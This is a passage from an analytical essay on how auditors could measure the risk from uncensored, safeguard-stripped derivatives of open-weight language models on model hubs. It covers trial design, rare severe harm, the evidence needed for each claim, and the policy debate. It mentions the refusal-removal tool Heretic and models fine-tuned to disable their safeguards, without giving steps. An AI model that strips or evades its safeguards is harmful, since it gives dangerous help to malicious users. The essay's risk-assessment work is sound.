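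A randomised trial could measure some of the added help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five practical tasks over eight weeks. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had language models. Researchers could adapt this to derivatives by giving one group an ordinary model and another its uncensored derivative. The tasks would have to be safe to carry out but close enough to dangerous work to trigger refusals.

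How much risk a release adds also depends on what the auditor thinks would have happened without it. A malicious user would have no private model to alter if there were no open-weight models. But if only one uncensored repository were missing, that user could download the parent model and run Heretic, which NPR reports can take as little as a few minutes. Releasing the original weights may therefore add a lot of risk while each altered copy adds very little.

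### Average rates and rare severe harm

An average compliance rate describes typical models, but the greatest danger may come from a very unusual one. Suppose a hub has a million models, all harmless except one that can give real help with a weapon that could kill thousands. A random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including that model, so the auditor will almost certainly find nothing. By the rule of three, she can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the models are dangerous, but that still allows for up to 1,000 of them.

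The average compliance rate can even fall while the danger rises. Suppose half of the million models comply with every request but are too weak to help anyone. The hub removes them all, and then someone uploads an uncensored version of a highly capable model. The share that complies has fallen from 50% to almost zero, but users can now get serious help from the hub that they couldn't get before.

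Weighting by downloads doesn't solve this problem, because one user with the skill and intent to exploit a dangerous model is enough to cause harm. Averaging over requests has the same weakness. A model that answers 40 mildly harmful requests out of 100 scores worse than one that answers only the most dangerous request.

An auditor worried about rare severe harm should look for the most capable models instead of a representative sample. She can list the strongest open-weight base models, find as many of their derivatives as possible and test them on the requests that matter most. The results won't give her a rate for the whole hub, but she doesn't need one for this purpose.

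### What each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Such models exist | One confirmed example |
| Popular ones comply more than their parents | Tests of the popular derivatives and their true parents with the same requests |
| This share of downloads goes to them | A random sample or nearly complete list, test results, reliable download counts and bounds for missing models |
| Harm has risen by this much | Comparable figures for two dates, with evidence on use, usefulness and what was available anyway |

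The first claim is no longer in doubt. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable their safeguards. A small team could support the second claim, because it requires neither a complete list of models nor an estimate of how many people use them. A claim about downloads takes much more work to support, and one about harm requires data that no hub holds.

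One way to estimate the harm is to multiply five quantities: downloads, users per download, the share of users who would do harm, the share of those who get useful help, and the share of that help they couldn't have got elsewhere. An audit measures compliance, which is only part of whether users get useful help. Suppose the download count is exact, but each of the other four quantities could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the combined error is about a factor of 3^√4, or 9. If the estimate is 100 extra crimes, the true number could then be anywhere from about 11 to 900. If all four errors go in the same direction, the range is about 1 to 8,100.

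### Two readings of the same evidence

Supporters of regulation or stricter hubs can argue that they don't need a figure for harm, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and by the time researchers have measured the damage it will be too late to prevent. Tech Against Terrorism favours intervening where people distribute and evaluate open models rather than banning them, and it asks governments to track the circulation of abliterated ones. 10a Labs points out that redistribution is the narrowest part of the supply chain, so acting against a few accounts would affect more models than spending the same effort on the many people who make the originals.

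Others find the evidence too weak to justify restrictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Restrictions would also affect security researchers and others with legitimate uses. Weidmann objects that restrictions would leave only the powerful with unrestricted models, and he is working to keep Heretic available if hubs remove abliterated models. If he succeeds, removing uncensored copies from a hub may inconvenience researchers without stopping determined criminals.

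The disagreement is largely about how much evidence to require before acting. Suppose enforcement would cost society 1 unit a year and prevent a tenth of a harm worth 1,000 units. Enforcement is then worthwhile only if the yearly chance of that harm is above 1%. An audit that finds 80% compliance doesn't show whether the chance is above 1%, or whether enforcement would prevent a tenth of the harm or almost none. People who accept the same audit can therefore reasonably disagree about whether enforcement is worthwhile.

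Agreement may be easier to reach on the most capable models, where a mistake could do the most harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes the most intensive evaluation, including outside audits, for releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them. A hub could apply the same principle to derivatives by checking uncensored versions of the strongest base models before the thousands of small ones.
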